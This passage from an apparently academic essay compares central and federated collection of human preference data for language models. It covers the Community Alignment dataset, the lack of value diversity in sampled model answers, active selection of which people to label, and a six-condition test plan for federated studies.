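A fair test of federation must compare it with the best a central project can do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a public dataset released by Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. 66% of the comparisons are not in English. PRISM, an earlier dataset built to capture diverse preferences, has 27,172 comparisons, of which 1% are not in English.

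Unlike HH-RLHF, Community Alignment records which annotator made each judgement. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can measure disagreement and try any rule for combining the judgements. The dataset weakens the argument that central projects cannot reach beyond a narrow group, but it doesn't refute it. The annotators came from only five countries, and they were recruited through a data-labelling platform, which would not give a developer access to a hospital's confidential cases.

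#### Preferences that no number of annotators can reveal

Before collecting the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples in each of the five countries, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Two reflected opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default. Preferences varied widely in every country. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Almost all of the models' answers in English leaned secular and favoured self-expression over security, a range that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

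This is a problem for collecting preferences because developers usually sample the answers for comparison from models like these. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, and all the sampled answers are secular. An annotator who would have preferred an answer that mentions faith has no way to show it, and asking more people who share that preference would not help. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one. Asking a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

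Zhang and colleagues also tested what models could learn from each kind of data. An AI judge labelled pairs of answers as if it always preferred one type of value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the original models only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing about that preference. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. Varied answers from one model worked better than ordinary samples from 21 models. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, which is reasonable for testing whether a preference can be learned but provides little evidence of whether people would like the models.

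Federated systems have the same weakness whenever the parties compare answers from one model, because even a thousand clinics cannot teach a preference that none of their answer pairs reflects. Clinics that write their own answers might do better. This could be an advantage of working locally, but it would need to be tested.

#### Choosing whom to ask

A central project can also direct its questions to the people it understands least. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who has AI-generated guesses about everyone's preferences and can afford real labels for only 20% of the comparisons. Their method uses several other models to estimate how wrong each guess is. It then picks the comparison with the largest value of approximately

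expected reduction in error × priority × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where U is a score for how accurately the data represent that person so far, and ρ sets how much extra weight badly represented people get. At ρ = 1 they get none. At ρ = −5, the same reduction in error counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with a score of 0.7 as for someone with a score of 0.9.

In tests on four collections of synthetic people at ρ = −5, using real labels for a fifth of the comparisons gave 75% to 86% of the average improvement from labelling all of them. For the worst-served tenth, it gave 72% to 105% of the improvement from full labelling.

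The extra weight for badly represented people seems to have contributed little. On the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the priorities, each of the finished model's scores changed by at most 0.13 percentage points, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the wrong guesses, regardless of whom they concerned. This would be harder on a federated server, which cannot see people's profiles, although parties could report where the shared model predicts them badly.

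### A test plan

Anyone testing these claims should first write down which of the three aims the model is supposed to meet, for which people, and how many people stand behind each group's results. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting all of this as a minimum. The study itself should then meet six conditions:

1. **Use real parties.** A divided public dataset cannot test whether local storage attracts new people, because everyone in it has already let someone pool their answers. Researchers could randomly invite clinics to either a pooled or a federated project, with the same organizer and the same pay. If 35 of 100 clinics joined the federated project and 20 of 100 joined the pooled one, chance would be an unlikely explanation.
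2. **Include a pooled baseline with the same combining rule.** Otherwise, a federated model might do better only because it used a fairer rule. Parties that refuse to pool cannot supply this baseline, so researchers would have to run it with parties that accept either arrangement.
3. **Report results for every group and for the worst-served one, using people's own held-out judgements.** The worst score can be misleading in small samples. If a model agrees with 20 groups equally often, 70% of the time, and each group supplies 100 judgements, the lowest score will typically be about 61% by chance. Researchers can find the worst group with half of the judgements and score it with the other half.
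4. **Check whether members agree with the party that speaks for them.** A hospital whose reward model favours X might agree with 54% of its staff overall, but with 90% of group A and 1% of group B.
5. **Repeat the comparison with privacy noise and attackers.** The results should cover honest parties only and show each group separately.
6. **Test open-ended tasks.** Members should compare answers that the finished models write, without knowing which model wrote which.

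The table applies these conditions to the two experiments on rules that favour the worst-served group and to the small test by Jiang and colleagues.

| Condition | Srewa and colleagues, and *APPA* | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real parties | No, public surveys divided by country or demographic group | No, two public datasets divided among five simulated parties |
| Pooled baseline with the same rule | No | Yes, for the average weighted by data size |
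| Group results on people's own judgements | Partly, average and worst-group scores, but measured against forecasts | Partly, human labels, but only average results |
| Members' agreement with their party | No | No |
| Privacy noise and attackers | Neither | Privacy noise only |
| Open-ended tasks | No, multiple choice | Partly, the pairs contain chat and Reddit answers, but the models only rank them |

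Wu et al. and Kim et al. came closer to meeting the first condition by treating each real annotator as a party. But they too used existing data, so none of those annotators had decided whether to join a federation.

Jiang and colleagues propose a benchmark that would report each party's win rate, the worst party's accuracy and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. They suggest building it by dividing public datasets such as HH-RLHF by language, subject or demographics. Community Alignment would be a better starting point because its median annotator made 67 comparisons, so researchers could hold back a fifth of them, about 13 per person, for testing. They could treat countries or age groups as parties, run the same rule on pooled and divided data, and check how well each party represents its own members, with and without noise and attackers. They would need new participants only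 to judge the finished models' answers and to find out who joins.
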